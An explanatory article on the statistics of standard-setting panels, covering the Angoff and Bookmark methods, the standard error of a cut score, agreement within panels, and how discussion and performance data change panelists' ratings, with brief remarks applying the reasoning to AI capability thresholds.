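# Internal consistency of standard-setting panels and the standard error of a cut score

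## What a cut score is and what its standard error measures

A cut score is the score at or above which a test taker goes into the higher of two categories, such as pass rather than fail or licensed rather than unlicensed. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the American testing organisation ETS, describes cut scores as selected points on a test's score scale that determine whether a score is sufficient for some purpose. One test can have several cut scores. Sorting pupils into four levels, for example, takes three. An AI capability threshold is a cut score on a scale of what AI models can do. When a model reaches it, a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or restrictions.

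Setting a cut score requires a judgment about how good is good enough, which test data alone cannot supply. Usually an organiser convenes a panel of experts, collects their judgments about what a barely adequate performance looks like, and averages them. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, stress that such panels usually only recommend a cut score, which a board or agency then adopts, adjusts or rejects. A second panel, equally qualified and following the same instructions, would almost certainly recommend a somewhat different number, and the standard error of the cut score is an estimate of how much such recommendations would differ.

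### The Angoff and Bookmark methods

The most heavily researched method of collecting the judgments comes from a 1971 handbook chapter by the psychometrician William Angoff. Cizek quotes Angoff's two versions in *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching module. In the first, someone imagines a "minimally acceptable person" and decides whether that person could answer each test item. The number of yeses is the cut score. In the second, which Angoff gave in a footnote and testing programmes adopted, each panelist states the probability that the borderline person would answer each item correctly. The sum of a panelist's probabilities is the score that panelist expects of a borderline test taker, and the cut score is the mean of those sums over the panel.

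With three panelists and four items (invented figures), the whole calculation fits in a small table:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| Panelist B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| Panelist C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 3.00 |

The sums average 2.60. Nobody can score 2.60 on four items, and Cizek rounds such results up, so the working cut score is 3.

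Panelist B rates every item lower than Panelist A does, perhaps because B has a weaker borderline candidate in mind. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, reviewed the wording that organisers give to panelists and found that the imagined candidate may be minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified", depending on the study. They also noticed that a definition their own institution had used was circular. It defined the minimally competent graduate as the one who meets the standard by the smallest possible margin, and the standard as whatever that graduate achieves. Panelists then fall back on the borderline candidates they have known, who differ from one panelist to another. Burr and colleagues would drop the imagined candidate and ask what minimum every candidate should achieve on each item, given the item's importance. They concede that this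 might lead panelists to compete on behalf of their own specialisms.

A 1993 National Academy of Education report on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American survey of school achievement, was harsher. It called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that panelists may be unable to form or keep in mind an abstraction like the borderline candidate. In 1996, Cizek remarked that these hypotheses had received little empirical study. Kampa, Wagner and Köller reported in *The standard setting process* (2019) that several specialists had since rejected the criticism, and they described the method as widely used. Many applications now add at least one more round, in which panelists see one another's estimates, often with data on how real test takers did on each item, and then estimate again.

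In the Bookmark method, panelists page through a booklet of items ordered from easiest to hardest. They place a marker where they think a borderline test taker's chance of answering correctly first drops below a set level, usually 67 per cent. A statistical model that links ability to the chance of answering each item correctly then converts the marker's position into a score.

### Two different standard errors

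The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a set of numbers from their mean. In the table above, the three sums lie 0, −0.40 and +0.40 from the mean. The squares of those distances add up to 0.32. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of panelists, gives 0.16, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.40 items. It describes how far apart the panelists are.

The standard error of the cut score describes how far the panel's mean would move if someone ran the whole study again. A mean of several people is steadier than any one of them, and the textbook estimate is

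$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the panelists' individual cut scores and *n* is the number of panelists. Here that is 0.40/√3, or about 0.23 items. Cizek's module has a fuller table, with 13 panelists and ten items. After the second round the individual cut scores ran from 63 to 79 per cent, with a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.65 percentage points. The formula turns this into a standard error of about 1.3 points. Because of the square root, halving it would take 52 panelists.

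The formula requires panelists to be drawn from their population randomly, independently and with equal probability, conditions Cizek takes from the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger. Organisers of real panels frequently break these conditions. They recruit the experts who are available, and by the second round the estimates are no longer independent because the panelists have seen one another's. The formula also holds everything except the panelists fixed, but another set of items or another facilitator might change the result too. Generalizability theory splits the variation into variance components for such sources.

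The standard error of measurement is the expected spread of one test taker's score over repeated testing. A candidate who can answer 73.8 per cent of a large pool of items like those in Cizek's table is exactly at the cut score. On tests of ten items drawn at random from the pool, her percentage correct will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.738 × 0.262 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, which is more than ten times the standard error of the cut score. Lengthening the test to 100 items would reduce this standard deviation to 4.4 points, but doubling the panel would not change it.

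So neither number can replace the other. The standard error of measurement indicates whether a candidate might have passed on another day, and the standard error of the cut score indicates whether the cut score might have been different. Measurement error raises some candidates' scores and lowers others, whereas a harsh panel that sets the cut score two points higher raises it for everyone.

Cizek summarises six provisions on standard setting from the 1985 edition of the profession's guidelines, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. One calls for the standard error of measurement near the cut score, but none calls for an estimate of how much the cut score itself varies. The 1999 edition calls for both. Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, quotes the newer provision, which calls for an estimate, "whenever feasible",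 of how much cut scores would vary if someone repeated the procedure.

### Kane's three kinds of evidence

A small standard error alone does not justify accepting a cut score. In *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, the measurement theorist Michael Kane (1994) distinguishes the passing score, which is a point on a scale, from the performance standard, which describes the minimally adequate level of performance. He argues that any interpretation of a passing score depends on the assumption that it corresponds to the performance standard. Whether that standard demands the right level of performance is a separate, political question. According to an article in The Bar Examiner, a magazine for the people who run American bar examinations, statistical analyses can inform the choice, but policymakers must make it.

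Kane's scheme, which he set out in 1994 and again in 2001, sorts the evidence for a cut score into procedural, internal and external. Procedural evidence concerns how the organisers ran the study: whom they selected, how they trained them, whether the panelists understood the task and trust the result. Internal evidence is about consistency, among panelists, from round to round, and between panels using the same method. For external evidence, researchers compare the cut score with something outside the study, such as the result of a different method or the pass rates it would produce. (Kampa and colleagues add a fourth element, the consequences of using the cut score.)

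These can conflict. Pitoniak had two panels apply two new methods to the same licensing items. The Item Cluster method gave consistent cut scores across the panels. Direct Consensus did not, but its cut scores implied pass rates closer to the examination's actual pass rates. Kampa and colleagues had nine experts set four cut scores on a science test that 3,641 German students took in their final school year. The cut scores passed the reliability checks and were sensibly related to how many science lessons the students had. But the experts lacked confidence in them, and the cut scores were a poor guide to readiness for university science, one of the two things the ministry wanted them for.

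Internal consistency would be a minor concern if cut scores could be checked against a good outside criterion. The 1999 *Standards* call for cut scores based on sound data about relevant criteria, but only "when feasible". Pitoniak, following Kane, says that no absolute criterion for validating a standard exists, and the available external comparisons are weaker than they look. A second method usually provides another set of human judgments. Pass rates are an awkward check in licensing because the same *Standards* forbid adjusting the required level to regulate how many people pass. Procedural evidence is necessary, but a well-run meeting can still produce a cut score that no other well-run meeting would reproduce.

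That leaves consistency, which we can at least measure. It mostly provides evidence against a cut score. When equally qualified panels set very different cut scores, it is hard to maintain that either one expresses the performance standard both panels were given. Agreement is weaker evidence in a cut score's favor, because the panels may have made the same mistake.

### Whether there is a true cut score to miss

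A cut score can be mistaken only if a correct one exists, and specialists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether one does. Much of the early work, as Jaeger described it in 1989, rested on the often unstated assumption that a standard-setting study resembles the estimation of a population parameter, with a right answer for the study to find. Gene Glass attacked the whole enterprise in 1978, calling the decisions behind standards "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". James Block and James Popham, among others, replied that standard setting was not arbitrary, or at least not in the sense of being capricious. Cizek recalls a short, intense debate that ended with no agreed theory.

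The practice of standard setting survived, but the idea that a cut score has a right answer lost support. Lorrie Shepard wrote in 1984 that the standard is a psychological construct in the minds of the panelists, and Jaeger came to hold that no right answer exists except, perhaps, in panelists' minds. Cizek's 1993 definition does not include even that exception. He modeled it on due process in law and defined standard setting as properly following a prescribed, rational system of rules that ends in the assignment of a number. In 2004, Cizek and colleagues called it a widely accepted tenet that panels do not search for a knowable boundary. Panelists translate a policy decision into a place on the score scale and thereby create the categories.

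The meaning of "error" depends on which of these views one takes. If a true cut score exists, error is the distance from it, and the average squared distance equals the square of the standard error plus the square of the bias, where bias is any displacement that all the panels share. Repeating the study reveals only the standard error. If every panel of specialists overrates borderline test takers by five points, a hundred panels could agree closely and all be five points off.

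In Jaeger's later view, a panel still estimates the average cut score that the whole population of suitable panelists would give, and any one panel can miss it. But that average reflects opinion and may be different for employers than for teachers, which is perhaps why Jaeger wanted samples from every population with a legitimate interest in the outcome.

On the procedural view, there is no true cut score to estimate. Two properly conducted studies can yield different cut scores without either being mistaken, just as two properly conducted trials can end in different verdicts. The variation still matters to a candidate whose licence depends on which panel met, and even Cizek, a proceduralist, lists the magnitude of error among the things a report on a standard-setting study should contain.

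All sides can therefore accept variation over repetitions as a meaning of the standard error, which doesn't require a true cut score. The meaning still depends on what counts as a repetition. Cizek's thirteen panelists could meet again on another day, thirteen new panelists could rate the same ten items, or thirteen new panelists could rate ten new items. Each choice defines a different universe of generalization, the set of panels, panelists, items and occasions over which the cut score should hold. The standard error generally grows as that universe widens.

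## Agreement within a single panel

When there is only one panel, an analyst has to estimate the error from differences among its members. One round of Angoff ratings is enough to compute the standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores, the textbook standard error and the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. Published studies often report it as "inter-rater reliability", and it is easy to misread.

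### Why correlation is not agreement

In this invented example, Panelist B rates every item 0.10 lower than Panelist A does.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Panelist B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |

The two panelists' ratings correlate at 1.00, but their cut scores, 70 and 60, are ten points apart. The standard deviation of the cut scores is 7.1 points, and dividing it by √2 gives a standard error of 5.0 points.

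The intraclass correlation hardly registers the gap. For one panelist's ratings it is

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{items}}{\sigma^2_{items} + \sigma^2_{panelists} + \sigma^2_{residual}}$$

where the three variance components are the variation between items, the variation in severity between panelists, and whatever is left over. Here they are 0.025, 0.005 and 0, so the coefficient is 0.83. Many studies report the version for the panel's average rating, which divides the last two components by the number of panelists. That comes to 0.91. A "consistency" version omits differences in severity altogether and would be 1.00. Nobody who saw only the 0.91 would guess that the panelists disagree by ten points.

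The coefficient mostly reflects how well the panel tells hard items from easy ones, so it is higher when the test has a wide range of difficulty. Panelists can also agree on the cut score when their ratings correlate negatively. If one panelist rates five similar items 0.66, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.64, and another rates them 0.64, 0.66, 0.65, 0.64 and 0.66, their ratings correlate at −1.00, but both set a cut score of 65 per cent.

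George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, provide a real example. Seven psychiatrists in Birmingham rated 50 multiple-choice items for fourth-year medical students, without discussing individual items or seeing how students had done. The intraclass correlation for the average of the seven was 0.82. Six months later a group of five, three of them from the original seven, reached 0.81. George and colleagues call this very good and cite a rule of thumb that 0.8 is satisfactory in high-stakes examinations. Working back from the averages, the coefficient for a single panelist is only about 0.39 in the first group and 0.46 in the second. And even a coefficient near 1 would leave open how far apart the seven cut scores were. (They also justify their statistical model by calling the panelists a random sample of all possible ones, while listing careful selection of panelists among the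 study's strengths.)

The standard deviation and the standard error are both in the right units, but people confuse them. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, a review of the Angoff method, describes the standard error of the final cut score as "equal to the standard deviation" of the panelists' cut scores. That is too large by a factor of √*n*, where *n* is the number of panelists. By Ricker's definition, recruiting more panelists would never make a cut score more precise. This looks like a slip, because three pages later Ricker distinguishes the two quantities and discusses how they are related.

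That later passage concerns the loss of independence after the first round, which led MacCann and Stanley to argue in 2004 that the standard error is inappropriate from then on. Ricker replies that common training makes panelists dependent on one another even before the first round, and that organisers can reduce the dependence by asking everyone to decide alone. The first reply strengthens the objection, since it extends the problem to round one. If panelists' errors lean the same way, the formula gives too small a figure. Ricker's definition would give a larger one, but not because it corrects for the shared error. It uses the standard deviation, which describes the spread among panelists and also shrinks when they influence one another.

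Small panels also estimate the spread of cut scores poorly. Cizek's 13 panelists had a standard deviation of 4.65 points. If the panelists are independent and their cut scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 3.3 to 7.7, which corresponds to a standard error between 0.9 and 2.1. With five panelists, the interval under the same assumptions runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed standard deviation, so close agreement among five people is weak evidence that a sixth would agree with them.

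### Consistency within one panelist

A panelist's ratings also have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives the borderline test taker a 40 per cent chance of answering an easy item correctly and an 80 per cent chance on a hard one is describing a very unlikely test taker. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies*, developed a way to detect such ratings, which he thought were frequent.

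His method uses item response theory, the family of models that also converts a Bookmark position into a score. From real test takers' answers, the analyst estimates a curve for each item that relates ability to the chance of a correct answer. In the three-parameter version, the chance for a person of ability θ is

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers, and *c* is the chance that a very weak one guesses correctly. The analyst then finds the ability at which the expected score on the whole test equals the panelist's own Angoff sum. At that ability the model gives a probability for every item, and the analyst compares these with the panelist's ratings one by one. The average absolute difference is *E*. Van der Linden's index of consistency is *C* = 1 − *E*/*M*, where *M* is the average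 of the largest errors the panelist could have made. Perfect consistency gives 1, and being as wrong as possible on every item gives 0.

Van der Linden (1982), in *Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique*, applied the method to a 25-item physics test taken by 156 tenth-grade pupils. Eighteen of the items fitted the Rasch model, a simpler model in which items differ only in difficulty. Eight panelists used the Angoff method and nine used the Nedelsky method. In the Nedelsky method, panelists strike out the answer options that a borderline test taker would recognise as wrong and assume a blind guess among the rest. He found serious errors with both methods, and considerably larger ones with the Nedelsky method.

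Four decades later, Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart applied the method to eight clinical academics at the University of Nottingham and found less serious inconsistency. Their 2023 paper, *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, analysed the panelists' ratings of two 90-item tests that 358 final-year medical students had sat. Average errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.16 and *C* from 0.74 to 0.83. They concluded that the panelists had been fairly consistent and that the errors were not serious.

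Those figures overstate the panelists' skill, because *C* can be high even for someone who ignores the items and gives them all the same rating. For the first test, the article prints the most consistent panelist's ratings of 20 items. These ratings averaged 0.60, with an average error of 0.15. Rating all 20 items 0.60 would have reduced the average error to 0.10. The panelist's ratings of these items have almost no correlation with the modelled probabilities, and one item received a rating of 0.75 where the model gave 0.36. The panelist must have done better on the other 70 items, since the average error over the whole test was 0.12.

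The index also does not measure severity. The analyst locates each panelist's borderline test taker from that panelist's own total, so a panelist who imagines a very strong or very weak borderline test taker still gets a perfect *C* by rating every item accordingly.

Researchers also disagree about which method produces more consistent panelists. In *Judgmental item analysis of the Nedelsky and Angoff standard-setting methods*, Chang (1999) ran three studies with 80 graduate students and found less inconsistency within panelists using Nedelsky, the reverse of van der Linden's result. The Nedelsky cut scores were also lower, especially for items the panelists found difficult. If Chang is right, choosing a method for its internal consistency also means choosing a lower cut score. But van der Linden's comparison rests on 17 panelists and 18 items, and Chang's panelists were students, so neither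 result seems strong enough to refute the other.

A related check compares ratings with how hard the items turned out to be. In the Nottingham data, the panel's average ratings correlated at 0.83 and 0.84 with the modelled probabilities, much higher than the individual ratings above, because averaging over eight people removes much of their individual error. But correlations don't show whether the ratings were too high or too low overall. The comparison is also only as good as the performance data. Ricker cites Goodwin's caution that ratings shouldn't be compared with the success rate of all test takers, since the panelists were judging borderline ones, for whom organisers often have no separate figures.

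Experts have not estimated item difficulty very well in studies that compared their judgments with actual difficulty. Benton found that difficulty estimates from fewer than ten test takers can correlate better with the true values than expert judgments do, a finding that prompted the simulation study *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* (2020). Tavakol and colleagues cite earlier work by Impara and Plake in which panelists overestimated performance on hard items and underestimated it on easy ones.

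Random errors of this kind have a limited effect on the cut score because they largely cancel when a panelist adds up the ratings. In *The effects of intrajudge consistency feedback in an Angoff standard-setting procedure*, panelists received feedback on which of their ratings were inconsistent with the rest. Between the first and third rounds, the unexplained share of the variance fell from 36 to 23 per cent, but the standard error for a fixed set of items fell only from 1.49 to 1.38.

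Errors in the pattern that Impara and Plake found do not cancel so easily. Suppose a panelist pulls every rating halfway toward 0.60. If a borderline test taker's true chances on the items average 0.60, the errors balance and the cut score is right. On a harder test where they average 0.40, the ratings will average 0.50 and the cut score will be ten percentage points too high. If every panelist did this, they would agree perfectly on that wrong cut score.

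### Bookmark judgments and booklet difficulty

An organiser can test for this kind of dependence by changing the difficulty of the material and checking whether the cut score moves. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) did this for the Bookmark method in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*. They noted that such evidence had rarely been published, although the method is widely used.

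In one experiment, content experts placed bookmarks in ordered item booklets that differed in difficulty. Suppose that in an easy booklet of 30 items (the numbers are invented), a borderline test taker has at least a 67 per cent chance of answering each of the first 22 items correctly, and that in a hard booklet this is true of only the first eight. A consistent panelist should place the bookmark after item 22 in the easy booklet and after item 8 in the hard one. Both positions should give about the same cut score, because the conversion to a score takes account of how hard the items at the bookmark are.

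Clauser and colleagues did not find this consistency. They report that booklets of different difficulty led to "substantial systematic differences" in the cut scores, and they question whether content experts can make the judgments the method requires.

The experiment shows that the cut score depends on the booklet. One of several possible explanations is that panelists respond to an item's place in the booklet as well as to its content. A panelist who feels that a borderline candidate should manage "about half" might put the marker near item 15 in both of the invented booklets. The cut score would then be too low for the easy booklet and too high for the hard one.

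The same five researchers ran a companion experiment that strengthened the finding but did not settle its explanation. In *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned experts to use either 67 or 80 per cent as the chance of success that determines where the marker goes. Panelists using 80 per cent should place the marker earlier, and the conversion should then bring the two groups to nearly the same cut score, but the cut scores differed substantially.

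Baldwin and colleagues asked only for "highly similar" cut scores from the two rules, and did not get them. Exact equality would be too much to ask, because the marker can only go between items. Where neighbouring items differ a lot in difficulty, even a flawless panelist will get slightly different cut scores from the two rules. The results still call for caution, because both experiments come from one team and they leave open whether Angoff panels would do better.

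In an ordinary Bookmark study, every panelist works from the same booklet and with the same response probability. If the booklet raises all their cut scores equally, the standard error does not reflect this, because it is calculated from the differences between panelists. The panelists could place their markers within a page of one another and produce a very small standard error, even though a different but equally legitimate booklet would have changed the cut score substantially.

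### Shared bias

The problem extends to anything that panelists have in common, such as their training, their profession or the students they have taught. The standard deviation is calculated after subtracting the panel's mean from each panelist's cut score, which removes any error they all share. Recruiting more panelists from the same background would make the reported standard error smaller without changing that shared error.

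In Birmingham, the seven psychiatrists' cut score of 58 passed all 78 students. Perhaps the class was competent, or perhaps seven people who taught in similar settings shared a lenient picture of the borderline student. An intraclass correlation of 0.82 is equally compatible with both. (George and colleagues' other method failed 15 per cent, but it placed the cut score one standard deviation below the students' average, which they themselves call arbitrary.)

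Tavakol and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, treat considerable variation between panelists as a possible sign of unrealistic standards. At the least, it suggests that panelists are not imagining the same borderline test taker. A large panel can produce a small standard error even when its members disagree widely. If 50 panelists want a cut score of 55 and another 50 want 75, the mean is 65 and the standard error is only about 1 point. That cut score would probably be reproducible, but no panelist proposed a standard near it. The spread is therefore worth reporting alongside the standard error. A cut score needs reasonable agreement among panelists, although agreement cannot establish that the score is right. Simulations can examine how closely agreement tracks accuracy because the analyst sets the correct cut score in advance.

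How the panelists came to agree matters too. Ricker describes a "conundrum" in which discussion and performance data raise reliability, but the higher figure may no longer reflect what each panelist believes. If seven panelists reach similar cut scores separately, each score is an independent, though imperfect, piece of evidence. If they reach them after an hour of discussion, they may agree partly because some deferred to others.

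## Change between rounds of judgment

Early panels rated once, and their members' cut scores often differed widely. In the 1980s, specialists responded by recommending several rounds with feedback in between, according to *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies* (Russell and Moncaleano, 2020). *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (Katz, 2019) describes the usual sequence, in which panelists train and practise, rate alone, discuss the results, and rate alone again.

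Panelists may see one another's estimates and real test takers' results on each item. They may also see which items they disagree on most, or what percentage of test takers would pass at the panel's provisional cut score.

Researchers then measure how far the panel's mean has moved and how much the spread has shrunk. The spread can shrink while the mean stays the same, and the mean can move without changing the spread if, for example, every panelist lowers their cut score by five points. Organisers tend to welcome a smaller spread, and Cizek lists a reduction in variability between rounds among the common checks on panelists' ratings.

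### A panel that voted five times

Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, report an unusually long sequence of rounds. Fourteen doctors judged the 320 items of a Korean medical licensing examination that 3,305 candidates had just taken. They voted yes or no on whether a minimally competent physician would answer each item correctly. Before the second vote, they discussed the results for 90 minutes and saw one another's cut scores, the average, and the pass rate it implied. The standard deviations in the table are the reported standard errors multiplied by √14.

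| Round | Mean cut score | Standard error | Standard deviation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217.4 | 4.45 | 16.7 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 206.6 | 2.20 | 8.2 | 93.0% |
| 3 | 200.4 | 1.22 | 4.6 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 199.6 | 1.05 | 3.9 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 198.7 | 0.91 | 3.4 | 95.1% |

The standard error fell from 4.45 to 0.91 with the same 14 panelists. Achieving that by recruitment alone would have required about 335 independent panelists. The mean cut score also fell by 18.7 points, about 20 times the final standard error, and about 229 more candidates would have passed as a result. Someone who saw only the last row would think the cut score was settled to within a point or two, although the same panelists had wanted a much higher one at the start of the meeting.

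The existing rule set the cut score at 60 per cent, or 192 points, and 96.6 per cent of the candidates had passed. The panel's cut score started 25 points above this and ended about 7 points above it. The panelists may have realised that they had pictured too strong a physician, or the pass rates may have drawn them toward a familiar result. Because discussion and pass rates were introduced together, the study cannot separate their effects.

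### The separate effects of discussion and data

In 2009, Clauser, Harik and colleagues used generalizability theory to separate the effects of discussion and performance data. They compared ratings made after discussion with ratings made after panelists had also seen the data. Discussion reduced the variation among panelists, but *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, reports that it did not bring their estimates closer to the proportions of test takers who answered correctly. Performance data did bring the ratings closer to actual results, according to Russell and Moncaleano's review of this research.

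A small British study, Novaković's *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (2008), found much the same and gives effect sizes. Seven panelists rated two tests at home and then revised their ratings at two meetings on one day. At the first meeting they only discussed the items. At the second they also saw how many candidates had answered each item correctly. Novaković compared the ratings with the results of borderline candidates, defined as those who scored within one standard error of measurement of a pass mark calculated from earlier data.

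| | Discussion only (27 items) | Discussion and data (28 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings changed, per panelist | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results | 0.23, then 0.19 | 0.60, then 0.79 |
| Change in average error per item | 0.2 percentage points (*d* = 0.11) | 2.6 percentage points (*d* = 1.3) |
| Cut score | 21, then 21 | 20, then 19 |
| Borderline candidates' mean score | 17.9 | 17.6 |

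The effect size *d* is the change divided by a standard deviation. A *d* of 1.3 is very large by the usual conventions, but here it represents a drop of 2.6 percentage points per item, which lowered the cut score by one mark. The panel still expected more of borderline candidates than they achieved.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The panelists predicted the second test much better even before they saw any data, and they always had the discussion-only meeting first. The chairperson had asked them not to reveal their exact ratings, which may have weakened the discussion. The data came from 117 candidates, including the 46 borderline ones, so a panelist who just copied the figures would have improved the correlation.

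Hurtz and Auerbach (2003) combined 113 standard-setting studies in a meta-analysis and found that panels that discussed their estimates tended to agree more closely and set higher cut scores. Panels that saw data on test takers tended to set lower ones. The highest cut scores and the closest agreement came from panels that worked from a common definition of the borderline test taker and also discussed their estimates. But studies with and without discussion can differ in other ways, so the higher cut scores may not be due to discussion.

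Deunk and colleagues studied 15 group discussions in 2014 and found no such pattern. Russell and Moncaleano report that the discussions reduced the spread, but some raised the cut scores and others lowered them. Neither the length of a discussion nor its focus predicted how much the spread shrank. Across these studies, the effect of discussion on the spread seems dependable, but its effect on the mean seems hard to predict.

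Showing panelists data on test takers also reduces the spread of their cut scores. Saunders and Linton (1985), in *The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score*, examined seven cases in which panelists revised their cut scores after seeing pass/fail data. The average cut score did not move consistently in either direction, but the spread fell consistently, and the panelists with the most extreme cut scores tended to moderate them. Some of that moderation would have happened without any data, because extreme first ratings are often partly due to chance. But chance would also move other panelists' cut scores away from the average and leave the overall spread about the same, so it does not explain the consistent fall.

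The largest set of panels comes from American medical licensing, where Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, analysed 18 panels for three examinations. Every panel's cut score changed significantly after the panelists saw performance data, and most of these changes altered the failure rate by a nontrivial amount. The spread among panelists generally decreased.

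### Why the usual standard error fails after discussion

The textbook formula, *s*/√*n*, requires independent panelists. Suppose instead that each panelist's cut score contains an error with variance *V*, and that the errors of any two members of the same panel have correlation *r*. We can then split each error into a part that the whole panel shares, with variance *rV*, and a part that belongs to the individual panelist, with variance (1 − *r*)*V*. The shared part is the panel effect, which would be different in another panel. Averaging over *n* panelists divides the individual part by *n* but leaves the panel effect as it was:

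$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = rV + \frac{(1-r)V}{n} = \frac{V[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

An analyst with one panel sees only the differences between panelists, and the panel effect cancels out of every difference. The observed variance *s*² therefore estimates (1 − *r*)*V*, and the textbook formula gives

$$\frac{s^2}{n} \approx \frac{V(1-r)}{n}$$

So a higher correlation makes the true variance of the mean larger and the apparent variance smaller. Dividing the first expression by the second and taking the square root gives the factor by which the textbook standard error is too small:

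$$\frac{SE_{true}}{SE_{apparent}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{1-r}}$$

With five panelists and a correlation of 0.3, this is √(2.2/0.7), or about 1.8. With ten panelists and a correlation of 0.5, it is √(5.5/0.5), or about 3.3.

A more intuitive way to express the loss is the effective number of panelists, the number of independent panelists who would give the same precision. The variance of a mean of *m* independent panelists is *V*/*m*. Setting this equal to the true variance above and solving for *m* gives

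$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The table applies these formulas to panelists whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, so that *V* is 25.

| Panelists | Correlation | Apparent standard error | True standard error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.87 | 3.32 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.57 | 2.0 |

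Increasing a panel from 10 members to 50 more than halves the apparent standard error but hardly changes the true one. As a panel grows, its effective number of panelists approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between panelists' ratings. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of panelists gives no more precision than two independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to any experts who rate, confer and rate again, including those at a two-round workshop on AI capabilities.

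Dividing the *observed* variance by the effective number still underestimates the standard error, because the observed variance already excludes the panel effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would come out at about 71 per cent of its true value.

A harder problem is that nobody can calculate *r* from a single panel. It is the correlation between panelists' errors over repetitions of the whole study, and is unrelated to how well their ratings correlate across items. To estimate it, an organiser needs several panels that worked separately, because the errors that a panel's members share show up only as differences between panels.

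### Corrected misunderstandings or conformity

Panelists may converge because the discussion corrects mistakes. For example, a panelist may have misread an item or pictured an average candidate instead of a borderline one. The cut score is then better after the discussion. Panelists may also converge because some of them give way to a confident colleague or to the majority, in which case the spread shrinks but the cut score is no more accurate. Fitzpatrick warned in 1984 that panelists may feel pressure to conform to the group's opinion, and in 1989 reviewed research on social influence in standard setting.

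Margolis (2011), in an earlier dissertation on the same 18 licensing panels, treated convergence as evidence of validity. The final cut scores had not changed systematically, and Margolis took this to mean that panelists were not simply bringing their ratings into line with the performance data. A sceptic could reasonably object that a panel that started above the data would come down to meet them and one that started below would go up, so complete deference to the data could produce changes in both directions. A better check would be whether each panel moved toward the data it saw.

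Comparing ratings with actual item difficulty also helps explain why ratings change between rounds. If discussion mainly corrected misread items, ratings should move closer to test takers' actual results, but in the 2009 study by Clauser, Harik and colleagues they did not. This is evidence against the explanation that discussion improves panelists' judgment, but it doesn't rule it out, because panelists might come to share a clearer picture of the borderline test taker and still misjudge which items that person would find hard.

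Researchers can test deference more sharply by giving panelists false data. In Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, panelists changed their ratings to fit the data whether the figures were accurate or manipulated. When Mee and colleagues warned panelists in 2013 that some of the figures were wrong, the panelists relied on them less. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, collected ratings online, without a group. In one of three exercises, an item that 10 per cent of minimally qualified candidates would answer correctly was shown as one that 90 per cent would. Across the exercises, panelists who had answered an item correctly tended to trust their own sense of its difficulty over the data. A researcher could test deference to colleagues, rather than to data, in the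 same way by showing panelists invented ratings and attributing them to other members.

New items can show whether panelists have learned something they can use again. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had a panel rate two mock nursing examinations. In the first round for the first examination, the ratings of 36 items had a standard deviation above 20 points. In the first round for the second, only three did. The earlier discussion may have given the panelists a common understanding, but they might also have learned what ratings their colleagues would accept, or the second set of items might have been easier to agree on.

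Who moves toward whom also matters. Zahra and Belfield describe an analysis of ten years of ratings from before and after discussion that accounts for each panelist's expertise and seniority. If junior panelists move toward senior ones even on items where their own ratings were closer to the actual difficulty, conformity is the more likely explanation. Asking panelists why they changed their minds is less reliable because, as Katz points out, people can report only the mental steps they are aware of. In a related setting, *Does group discussion of student clerkship performance* found that members of a medical school's grading committee changed 76 of 297 decisions after discussion, and only seven of those changes had been anticipated. In written comments, members mentioned the influence of others as well as new data and clarification, so conformity and new information can both contribute to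 changes in the same meeting.

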